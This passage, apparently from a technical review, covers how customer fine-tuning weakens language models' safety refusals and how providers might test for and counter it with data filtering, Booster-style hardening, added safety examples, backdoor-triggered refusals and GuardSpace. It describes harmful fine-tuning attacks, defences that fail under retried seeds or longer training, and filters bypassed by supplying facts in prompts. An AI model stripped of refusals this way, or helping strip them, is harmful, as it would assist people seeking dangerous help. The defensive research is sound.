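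The judge can also cause problems. SORRY-Bench's judge assesses whether the model gave substantial help, not how harmful the answer is. One request asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. Llama replied with a vague remark about the economy, which a separate toxicity classifier scored at 0.04 out of 1. Mistral wrote a list of crude insults, which scored 0.90. The judge counted both answers as fulfilling the request. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark and judge.

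Fraser and colleagues describe both of their models as instruction-tuned, but the paper's download links lead to the pretrained versions. If they trained those versions, part of the rise in harmful answers may come from a model learning to answer requests at all, and there would be a more mundane explanation for why training on its own answers did so little damage. The spread between repeated runs would still matter.

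### What a trial needs to contain

Since published scores predict so little, a provider can instead fine-tune each candidate model on a trial basis and test the result. The trial data should come from the customer wherever possible. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained open chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. The share of SORRY-Bench requests that the models firmly refused fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information, so a provider that tests on a sample with that information removed and then trains on the raw messages could underestimate the damage.

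The sample also has to be large enough. The Llama model in *When Safety Routing Breaks* lost many of its refusals after training on 5,000 Alpaca records, but a LoRA trial on a hundred would not have revealed the problem. The trial should use about as many updates as the real job, with the same settings and on the same service. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harm score fell, probably because of OpenAI's safeguards, and no trial on an open model would have predicted that drop.

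The tests should cover more than one benchmark and, for a customer with users abroad, more than one language. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries improved by about 8 points on a standard measure, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as judged by an automatic classifier, rose by 4.5 points. The researchers also tested whether general damage to the model could explain such a rise. An earlier fine-tune on instructions had raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points in one run, while random weight changes of the same size moved it by 0.3 points or less, so the content of the update must matter as well as its size.

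A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on these refusal tests, so the trial has to include harmless requests too. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes tests that pair each request the model should decline with a similar, legitimate one it should complete. The company tested both kinds of request before and after training. Its companion post, *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), gives the example of a defence analyst who asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one as a "training exercise". A provider choosing a base model wants one that can still tell such requests apart after the customer's training.

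The provider should compare the safety of fine-tuned candidate models only when they are about equally good at the customer's task. Otherwise a model can look safe because it has learned very little from the fine-tuning.

### Runs and costs for five candidates

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the provider wants to detect. With *n* runs per model and the 6-point standard deviation between seeds from Cao and colleagues' runs, the difference between two averages has to exceed

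1.96 × 6 × √(2/n)

points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The costs below use what Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI in 2025 to tune GPT-4o-mini for five epochs, which was $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, whose records are longer.

| Runs per model | Detectable difference | Runs for five models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 points | 5 | $90–190 |
| 3 | 10 points | 15 | $260–570 |
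| 5 | 7 points | 25 | $440–950 |
| 12 | 5 points | 60 | $1,050–2,280 |
| 31 | 3 points | 155 | $2,700–5,880 |

Three runs for each of the five candidates, or 15 in total, looks like a sensible minimum. That would be enough to identify a model as fragile as Llama-3.1-8B was in the eight-model comparison, but not to separate models a few points apart. The thresholds in the table are also slightly too low, because five candidates make ten pairs and one of those pairs may well appear to differ by chance. Allowing for all ten raises the threshold for three runs from 10 points to about 14.

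A provider could save money by running all five candidates three times each, then running the best two nine more times each. That takes 33 runs instead of 60 and still gives those two twelve runs each. If their scores are still within 5 points of each other, the provider may as well choose the one that does the customer's task better.

Adding benchmarks and repeating tests requires no extra training runs, only more answers to generate and judge. Testing 15 tuned models and the five originals on 440 harmful and 440 harmless requests, with five repeats of each, would produce 88,000 answers, most of which can be short. Using several benchmarks also helps with the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests, which more seeds would not remove.

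These sums are small for a provider, but nobody will spend $500 on trials for a single customer whose training costs $38. The provider would have to run the trials once for each common type of customer data and reuse the results. Testing six data types on five models with three seeds would take 90 runs, and each new model offered would add 18. Larger models would cost more per run.

The reused results could guide the choice of model, but they could not replace a test of the fine-tuned model. The damage in *SafeTune*'s experiments depended on both the model and the subject of the training data, and *SafeTune* recommends measuring each deployed model instead of inferring its safety from the subject alone. Khan and colleagues want tuned models retested in conditions relevant to their use, and they criticise governance that relies on tests of the base model.

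### The guidance from NVIDIA and Microsoft

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published joint guidance for businesses, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. Microsoft's announcement, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), describes it as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, counts 30 types of risk in it under five headings: bias, content, cybersecurity, data protection and how people and AI interact.

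The guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact, so a company that checks only task performance would miss the problem. The two firms also advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer published. Without this check, a published safety score may not apply to the downloaded model, because someone may have modified and repackaged it since the developer tested it.

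Model Risk Bench, the set of evaluations and training techniques that NVIDIA and its partners built to go with the guidance, includes an explicit second test. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026), NVIDIA expects a company to choose a model, evaluate its abilities and risks, train it further to add protections, and then evaluate it again to confirm that they work. Khan and colleagues worry about a different case, in which a company fine-tunes a model for a medical or legal task without intending to change its safety, and so has less reason to think of testing it again.

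## Models prepared in advance to withstand later training

If none of the available models refuses harmful requests reliably enough after customer training, a developer can try to build one that better withstands that training. One method is to filter the most dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it and customer training has no such knowledge to restore. Another is to harden the model during alignment by teaching it to refuse while simulating the damage that customer training might do. The evidence for filtering is stronger, but filtering covers only a few subjects and does not protect refusals.

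### Filtering out a subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of filtering. The researchers removed material related to biological weapons from the text used to pretrain their models. They then tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and gene editing. The questions are harmless in themselves, but experts chose them as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

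The full filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. Because the classifier processed so little of the data, it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

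The strictest version of the filter removed every document the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, which must have included a lot of harmless biology. A milder version used the classifier for the last stage of pretraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents instead of 9.36%.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, enough for the unfiltered one to score 50% on WMDP-Bio. That score is weak evidence of biology knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a version that never shows the model the options together, so it has to assign a high probability to the right answer on its own. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores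 on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology did not decline.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the 24,453 documents. Two passes through the documents took 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates, and the models' scores on the biology questions stayed low. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. They estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as such methods.

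A second test is closer to what an honest customer does. When the researchers fine-tuned on general text from Wikipedia, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with weapons. The filtered models showed no more knowledge of weapons than before. Harmless data can restore knowledge that a model has learned to suppress, but the filtered models had never learned this material and the Wikipedia text didn't supply it.

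The tenfold advantage may not hold in general. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar comparison with medical text and models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using a different method of suppressing knowledge as the baseline. At the largest size, undoing the filter took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing the baseline when the filter had removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter did. It took 13 times as much when the filter had removed individual tokens. The advantage of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for commercial models, but larger models also relearned the subject with less fine-tuning relative to the computation used to pretrain them.

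These ratios are more informative than a count of updates survived because they measure how much effort it takes to undo the protection. *DETER* (2026), which tries to suppress a subject during pretraining, uses a similar measure: it tunes the attacker's learning rate, then finds how much fine-tuning the model needs to match an unfiltered one.

The cost is still low in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, estimate that attacks on this scale cost perhaps tens of dollars. Good data may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP question sets and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker using a fine-tuning service would also have to upload about 150 million tokens about pathogens, which the company can read and could notice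 much more easily than ten bad records.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

Filtering fails if someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

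This weakness is less serious for a provider than for a developer that releases its weights. The provider runs the model, so it can inspect prompts and decide which search tools the model may use. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage, because a provider could connect a model that lacks specialist knowledge to a specialist database for trusted customers only. They also point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it themselves.

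### Lacking knowledge and refusing to share it

A model that doesn't know how to do something may still try to help. Suppose a customer trains a filtered model on general instructions and it stops refusing requests. If asked for help with a biological weapon, it would probably give a poor answer, but it would explain how to rob a bank as well as any other model, because that takes no rare knowledge. A test of harmful compliance could count both answers as failures, so filtering might hardly change the results of most fine-tuning experiments, even where it made the model much less dangerous.

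O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic or generally harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that a filter can remove precise facts because those come from a small set of documents, but that a tendency such as toxicity, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular facts.

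Casper and colleagues make the same distinction in their review of the research. Filtering whole scientific fields seems to give lasting protection, while filtering for refusal, toxicity or very narrow scientific topics does not. They also cite a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the results depend on how the filtering is done. They doubt that filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because both need much the same knowledge. A provider should therefore treat filtering as protection against a few catastrophic uses and find another way to preserve refusals.

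### Training against simulated damage

Hardening is aimed at the refusals themselves. It leaves open which alignment examples to use and changes how the model learns from them.

An early method came from Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*. They noticed that after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a model's representations of its alignment examples had moved, and that they moved further when more of the data were harmful. They proposed teaching the model to refuse even when something disturbs those representations:

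min over *w* of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(*w*, ε)

Here *w* is the model's weights and L is its error on the alignment examples when the training program adds a disturbance ε to the representations in each layer. The inner maximum is the error under the worst disturbance of size ρ or less, and the outer minimum is over the weights, so that the model learns to refuse despite that disturbance. In practice, each update takes two passes through the model. The first finds the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the second trains the model with its representations shifted in that direction. The only training data the method needs are harmful requests paired with refusals.

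Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulated the customer's training more directly, using harmful requests with compliant answers as well. Their method minimises

f(*w*) + λ [h(*w*) − h(*w* − α∇h(*w*)/‖∇h(*w*)‖)]

where f is the error on refusals and h is the error on harmful answers. A model with a low h is good at giving harmful answers. The second h inside the brackets is the error after one simulated step of harmful training, of length α, so the brackets contain the progress that step would make. The method penalises this progress with strength λ while f keeps teaching the model to refuse.

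For a small step, the progress is roughly α‖∇h(*w*)‖. Booster therefore trains the model towards weights where the harmful error is almost flat, so that a harmful record in the customer's data produces only a small update. But this holds only near the starting point, and the formula does not prevent a long training run from moving the weights out of the flat region.

### How much hardening helped

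The table gives harmful compliance for Llama-2-7B in the Booster experiments, after training on 1,000 records. The customer's task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers replaced some of the records with harmful ones.

| Harmful share of records | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
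| 15% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Booster reduced harmful compliance from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. It did not reduce accuracy on the reviews, which was 93.2% with 10% harmful records, compared with 93.1% after ordinary alignment. But the protection weakened with longer training. When the customer had 2,500 records, a tenth of them harmful, harmful compliance on Llama-2-7B was 50.9% with Booster, compared with 75.3% with ordinary alignment.

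Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods again while developing their own. When a fifth of the records were harmful, harmful compliance averaged 33.6% over four customer tasks after ordinary alignment with no added defence. Booster lowered the average to 19.0%, but Vaccine raised it to 40.9%.

Booster was also less effective than its average suggests on one of the four tasks, AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. There it reduced harmful compliance only from 39.5% to 36.9%. The original Booster paper reported a similar drop, from 40.7% to 36.7%. General instructions caused most of the safety loss in Cao and colleagues' comparison of eight chat models, so Booster seems to help least with the data for which providers most need it. However, both AlpacaEval tests used 100 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the other tasks, and the longer training may explain the weak results.

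The experiments also provide little evidence about customers whose data are entirely harmless. In the top row of the table, the undefended model gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of requests, so there was no damage for a defence to prevent. A fair test would be to train a hardened model on Alpaca or Dolly with no harmful records added.

Another doubt is whether hardening works when the customer's harmful records differ from the examples the provider used. In the Booster experiments, the simulated attack, the customer's harmful records and the test requests all came from the BeaverTails collection. A real provider can't expect such a match. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) tested several hardening methods on Llama-3-8B, drawing the provider's and customer's harmful examples from different sources. The methods did substantially worse than the paper's own defence on both safety and task accuracy,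 and the paper suggests that they overfit to the provider's examples. Although the paper was proposing a rival method, this explanation is plausible.

### The hybrid defence of September 2026

Vaccine protects representations and Booster protects weights, so it is natural to combine them. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, did so in a method called VaccineBooster. Each update follows the gradient

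g = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s comes from the refusals, with the representations disturbed as in Vaccine. The other two terms are the gradients of the harmful error before and after Booster's simulated step.

They aligned Llama-2-7B with 5,000 refusals, using 1,000 harmful examples for the simulation, and then attacked it at a single strength, one pass over 500 harmful records. They tested each model on ten harmful requests, and every model refused all ten before the attack. The moderation score in the table is the average rating from OpenAI's moderation service, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is safer.

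| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| Both, second run | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |

The researchers did not report harmful compliance. The closest figure they gave is the share of answers without an explicit refusal, which was 80% in the first hybrid run and 60% in the second. They did not measure task accuracy, because the attack data contained no ordinary task, and they did not test an undefended model. The experiment therefore cannot show whether any of the three defences worked.

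Akram and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off, in which disturbing the representations makes the content safer and Booster's term preserves the refusals. They acknowledge that the evidence is weak, because the difference between five refusals and two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), and two runs of the same method differed by almost as much.

Another problem with the comparison is that Akram and colleagues set λ, the strength of Booster's term, to 0.001, while the original Booster experiments used 5. In those experiments, a λ of 0.1 reduced harmful compliance only to 25.6%, compared with 8.3% at 5. At a hundredth of that strength, and with much gentler alignment training overall, Booster's term may have had almost no effect, in which case the apparent trade-off could be mostly noise.

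The Booster paper had already tried combining Vaccine and Booster, with more data. It used 500 alignment examples and averaged the results over five sizes of customer dataset. Harmful compliance was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. Task accuracy was 93.8%, 94.1% and 93.4%, respectively. The combination may therefore lead to slightly less harmful compliance than Booster alone, but also slightly lower task accuracy.

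### Settings the developers did not try

Developers of hardened models often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning updates or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two hardened models, RepNoise and TAR, largely with the developers' own code and settings. Small changes to the test, sometimes just a different random seed, could make the defences fail. At some learning rates, the worst of five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

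They compare a sound safety claim to the rating on a household safe, which certifies that it will resist an expert with common tools for fifteen minutes. A developer could likewise state which training settings a model withstands, and for how long.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven hardening methods on a common benchmark in 2026, applying each to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They searched for the most damaging training settings that left the model's general ability largely intact. None of the methods reliably withstood this training. Booster and three others scored within 0.04 of the undefended models on a harm scale from 0 to 1, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

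That search assumes an attacker who has downloaded the weights and can train them in any way. A provider can reply that its customers lack this freedom, because it chooses the learning rate and the number of updates and can stop a job at any time. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this. They also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences against it. Booster then cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full attack, the tuned defences still ended with harm scores of 0.82 or higher.

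A provider's control over the training settings helps only if the provider restricts them. Microsoft lets customers choose the number of passes over the data and the learning rate, and Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster's protection weakens considerably as either increases. A provider relying on Booster would have to cap both, which would give some customers a worse model. It would also need to limit the size of the dataset, since going from 1,000 records to 2,500 removed most of the benefit on Llama-2-7B. That limit might be tight, because a single pass over about a thousand records takes only 64 updates of 16 records each.

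Random variation between training runs is also outside the provider's control. If a defence fails with one random seed in five, an attacker can keep trying until it fails, and a service that runs thousands of jobs will also hit failing seeds by accident. Hardening could still lower the average damage across honest customers, which Qi, Wei and colleagues treat as a separate goal from stopping every attacker.

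### Who pays, and what a provider can buy

Hardening takes little computation. Aligning Llama-2-7B took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours without, and each customer's job took six minutes either way. The hybrid method needs about four passes per update, compared with one for ordinary alignment. Whoever aligns the model does this extra computation only once.

The loss of general ability is a bigger problem because it affects every customer, including those whose data would never have weakened the model's refusals. Booster's own tests missed this loss because they measured only performance on the customer's task. Hossain and colleagues found that Booster's default settings lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by 14 points from about 45%. Tuning Booster reduced the loss to 8 points. TAR's published model scored about 18%,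 although 8 points of its loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format. Two other methods left Llama models at 7 to 9%, which is no better than guessing. A customer who noticed such a loss would switch to another provider.

Filtering causes problems for fewer customers. A vaccine company might find that the model lacks background knowledge the company needs, and that fine-tuning on its own papers adds that knowledge only slowly, for the same reason that the attack failed. Filtering also costs the developer more than the 0.83% suggests, because making a filtered version of an existing model requires repeating the whole of pretraining.

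A provider can't yet buy a competitive model with well-documented protection of either kind. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models but did not train them to follow instructions, and the models are weaker than other open models of similar size. Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. As of August 2025, none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result, and in March 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that the documentation still often omitted such details. Most publicly available hardened models are research versions of older Llama models.

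A provider could harden an open model itself, since the code for Vaccine and Booster is public and Hossain and colleagues have applied Booster to finished chat models. The provider would have to tune the defence for each model and check which abilities the model had lost. Only the developer could do this for a closed model, and customers would have to rely on the developer's claim that the protection worked.

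## Adding safety examples and limits to the customer's training run

A provider that cannot get a hardened base model can still change the customer's training run. The simplest change is to mix safety examples into the customer's records. The training program then minimises

−Σ log p(answer | request) − Σ log p(refusal | harmful request)

where the first sum runs over the customer's records and the second over the safety examples. The second sum penalises weight changes that weaken refusals, which the first sum alone does not do.

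### How much a few hundred refusals do

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a model like Meta's LLaMA became substantially safer when a few hundred safety examples, or 3% of the training data, were included in fine-tuning it to follow instructions. This did not make the model significantly less capable on standard benchmarks. Later papers call the method SafeInstr.

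In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) add a secret phrase to each safety example, so that the model learns to associate the phrase with refusing harmful requests. The provider later inserts the same phrase into the prompt whenever someone uses the tuned model. The method works like a backdoor attack, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave, except that here the trigger produces safe behaviour. It only works while the provider runs the model, because a customer who downloaded the tuned weights could leave the phrase out.

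Hsiung and colleagues tested SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) on the Llama-2-7B models they had aligned with different sets of refusals. For SafeInstr, they added safety examples equal to 3% of Alpaca and SAMSum and 10% of the two small harmful datasets. For BEA, they used 1% and 10%. The table shows harmful compliance after customer training for the models aligned with the 5,000 refusals most similar or least similar to the customer data.

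| Customer data | Most similar refusals | Least similar | Most similar + SafeInstr | Most similar + BEA | Least similar + SafeInstr | Least similar + BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 39.00% | 35.67% | 4.33% | 6.00% | 2.00% | 2.33% |
| Alpaca | 44.67% | 39.67% | 27.67% | 14.67% | 17.33% | 5.67% |
| Pure Bad | 67.00% | 69.67% | 46.67% | 30.67% | 40.67% | 27.00% |
| List | 74.33% | 71.67% | 69.67% | 62.67% | 58.67% | 58.33% |

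On SAMSum, choosing the least similar alignment data lowered harmful compliance from 39.00% to 35.67%, a difference of ten answers out of 300, which is less than one standard error. Adding 3% safety examples lowered it from 39.00% to 4.33%, a difference of 104 answers. Averaged over the four datasets, harmful compliance fell by about 2 percentage points with the choice of alignment data, 19 with SafeInstr and 28 with BEA. A provider that can do only one of these should add safety examples.

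The methods were weaker on the other datasets. After training on Alpaca with SafeInstr, the model still answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. In Pure Bad, a hundred openly harmful records outnumbered the ten safety examples. Neither method helped much on List, even though it contains only harmless records.

The tables also suggest that timing matters more than quantity. A model that had learned no refusals before the customer's training, but had 3% safety examples during it, answered 17.67% of harmful requests after training on SAMSum. It saw only about 480 safety examples, since SAMSum has about 16,000 records. A model that had learned all 7,774 refusals beforehand, but had no safety examples during training, answered 29.67%. On Alpaca the two approaches were almost equal, at 31.67% and 32.33%. The safety examples came from a different collection than the refusals, so their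 quality may explain part of these results. Using both approaches worked best, with 2.67% on SAMSum and 21.67% on Alpaca.

The customer would probably not have noticed the safety examples. With SafeInstr, the Alpaca models in the table scored 6.79 and 6.68 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.89 and 6.78 without it. Scores for the SAMSum summaries changed by less than a point. MT-Bench scores varied more with BEA, falling by 0.8 for one alignment set and rising by 0.7 for another, but the test has only 80 questions, so this may be noise.

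These results all come from single runs on one rebuilt model, and one is particularly odd. After List training with BEA, the model that had never learned to refuse answered 14.00% of harmful requests, while the models with alignment data answered between 54% and 64%. Hsiung and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure in the table.

### Safety examples that resemble the customer's task

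Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, study customers who train on tasks with definite answers, such as multiple-choice questions. They write safety examples in the format and prompting style of the customer's own records, and report that this restores refusals more effectively than existing methods while keeping task performance similar. If every customer record begins "Summarise this conversation", a matched safety example would begin the same way, then contain a harmful request, and end with a refusal. SafeStyle, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, also matches a small set of safety examples to the style of the customer's data.

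Matching the format of the safety examples to the customer's records probably helps because the model then has to learn to refuse based on a request's content rather than its format. If all the safety examples are plain questions and all the customer's records are conversations to summarise, the model can fit both by refusing plain questions and complying with summary requests, whatever their content.

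This shortcut may have made SafeInstr look more effective on SAMSum than it was. The test requests were plain instructions, much like the safety examples, so a model that refused harmful requests only in that format would have scored well. Alpaca's records are also plain instructions, so the model could not use format to tell them apart from the safety examples, and SafeInstr did much worse on Alpaca. Testing the SAMSum model with harmful requests inside conversations would show whether its refusals depended on format.

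Eiras and colleagues' advice concerns safety examples within the customer's run, so it need not conflict with that of Hsiung and colleagues, who want the refusals a model learned before that run to be as unlike the customer's data as possible. Nothing reinforces those earlier refusals during the run, so if resemblance does expose them to the customer's weight updates, it can only do harm. The model sees the safety examples, by contrast, on every pass through the data. If they resemble the customer's records, they should act on the same weights that those records are changing and counteract the changes.

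The two groups also define resemblance differently. Hsiung and colleagues measure the cosine similarity of representations, while Eiras and colleagues copy a format. A direct test would train four models, one for each combination of similar or dissimilar alignment data with matched or plain safety examples. No published study appears to have done this. The evidence that similar alignment data causes harm is weak, so there may be no conflict to explain.

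### Restricting the weight updates

Training with added safety examples can still change the weights in any direction. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which restricts training to changes that should not affect how the model processes harmful requests.

The method first runs several hundred harmful prompts through the base model and records the inputs that reach each layer. If those inputs are the columns of a matrix *X*, the next step is to compute

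C = XXᵀ

and find the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are zero. These are directions that none of the harmful prompts used. With those eigenvectors as the columns of Q̂, the matrix

P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

keeps the part of an input that lies in the unused directions and deletes the rest, so PX = 0. A layer with frozen weights *W*′ then computes

W′x + BAPx

and the customer's training changes only *B* and *A*, as in LoRA. For any of the recorded harmful inputs the second term is zero, whatever values *B* and *A* take. The layer's output stays the same, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on up to the model's answer.

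GuardSpace starts *B* and *A* from the part of the original weights that matters least for the harmful prompts, instead of starting *B* at zero. It then adjusts *W*′ so that the whole model is unchanged before training.

The guarantee is exact only for the sampled prompts, and probably isn't exact even for those. The researchers build P from 520 prompts, which would contain several thousand tokens, probably more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer input in Llama-2-7B. Few eigenvalues, if any, would then be exactly zero, so the method presumably has to treat very small ones as zero. Protection against new requests also depends on how broad the sample is. With 120 prompts, harmful compliance after training was 24.8%, but with more than 220 it settled at around 4% to 6%.

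The next table gives results for three chat models after training on 900 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 harmful records. The first figure in each cell is harmful compliance and the second is mathematics accuracy.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 56.0% / 23.8% | 30.0% / 66.4% | 50.0% / 69.8% |
| SafeInstr | 17.6% / 19.3% | 7.2% / 63.0% | 2.8% / 76.2% |
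| BEA | 38.8% / 21.0% | 8.4% / 54.6% | 4.8% / 65.0% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% / 28.0% | 3.2% / 65.4% | 2.8% / 70.2% |

GuardSpace kept harmful compliance low on all three models. On Llama, the rate was 2.4% even when a fifth of the records were harmful, compared with 60.0% for LoRA alone. Nearly all of this protection comes from the matrix P. Removing it raised harmful compliance on Llama to 52.0%, whereas removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%.

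The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set the number of safety examples for SafeInstr and BEA at 10% of the number of harmful records, so a job of 1,000 records, 100 of them harmful, had ten safety examples, or 1%. On ordinary data, Hsiung and colleagues also used 1% for BEA, but 3% for SafeInstr. A provider could add more at almost no cost. GuardSpace also trained additions of rank 128, compared with rank 8 for LoRA, which gives it sixteen times as many trainable numbers in a layer of the same size. This may partly explain its higher accuracy on Llama.

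The most relevant result for honest customers comes from training data with no harmful records. The base Llama model's harmful compliance was 2.4%. After training on GSM8K alone, it was 8.8% with LoRA, 5.2% with SafeInstr and 2.8% with GuardSpace. Accuracy was 24.6%, 20.5% and 26.0%, respectively. GuardSpace therefore prevented almost all of the increase seen with LoRA, though that increase was only 6.4 percentage points.

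The paper does not report how much computing GuardSpace requires. The decompositions depend only on the base model and the harmful prompts, so a provider could compute them once and reuse them for every customer. Each job would then need one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

Restricting what a model can learn may also make it worse at the customer's task. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) freezes the weights and trains small edits to the model's representations, penalizing edits that move them along directions associated with refusal. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.9% of AdvBench requests, compared with 70.5% for LoRA. But its accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0% instead of 76.0%, and it lost about 6 points on two other tests. Gemma-2-9B lost 10 points on GSM8K.

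RefusalGuard's safety figures are also inconsistent. RefusalGuard reports that the protected Llama model refused 99% of the AdvBench requests, yet that 21% of its answers received the worst possible grade for harm. A real refusal should get the best grade. The model may have opened with refusal phrases and then helped anyway, in which case the 0.9% figure is far too low.

### Giving harmful records less influence

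Antibody, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, lets the weights move freely but reduces the influence of records that look harmful. It judges each record by asking the model itself. For a request *x* with the customer's answer *y*, it computes

r = log p(y | x) − log p(refusal | x)

where the refusal is a stock sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request". A well-aligned model finds the refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful records get low scores. Antibody then turns the scores in each batch of 16 records into weights that add up to 1:

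wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

In the experiments τ is 1. If a batch had two records, with scores of 3 and −2, the first would get 99.3% of the influence on that update and the second 0.7%. The program recalculates the scores at every update, so the harmless records gain influence as the model gets better at the customer's task.

This only works while the model can still distinguish harmful records from harmless ones. Antibody therefore hardens the model beforehand, in much the same way as Booster, and also trains it to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful training. When Llama-2-7B was trained on GSM8K with a fifth of the records harmful, the undefended model complied with 23.9% of harmful requests. Hardening alone reduced that to 13.0%, weighting the records as well reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal training reduced it to 1.2%. With all three, accuracy on the mathematics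 was 15.1%, compared with 10.9% without any defence.

Across four customer tasks, harmful compliance averaged 7.0% with Antibody and 33.6% without a defence. Most of the remaining harmful compliance came from AlpacaEval, the set of general instructions, where Antibody reduced the rate only from 39.5% to 24.2%. Lisa, an older method that alternates between customer data and safety examples and limits how far the weights drift, had a lower rate on the same task, 11.4%. With Antibody, harmful compliance was also below 1% for Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B after training on GSM8K, but it was 11.3% for Gemma after training on film reviews.

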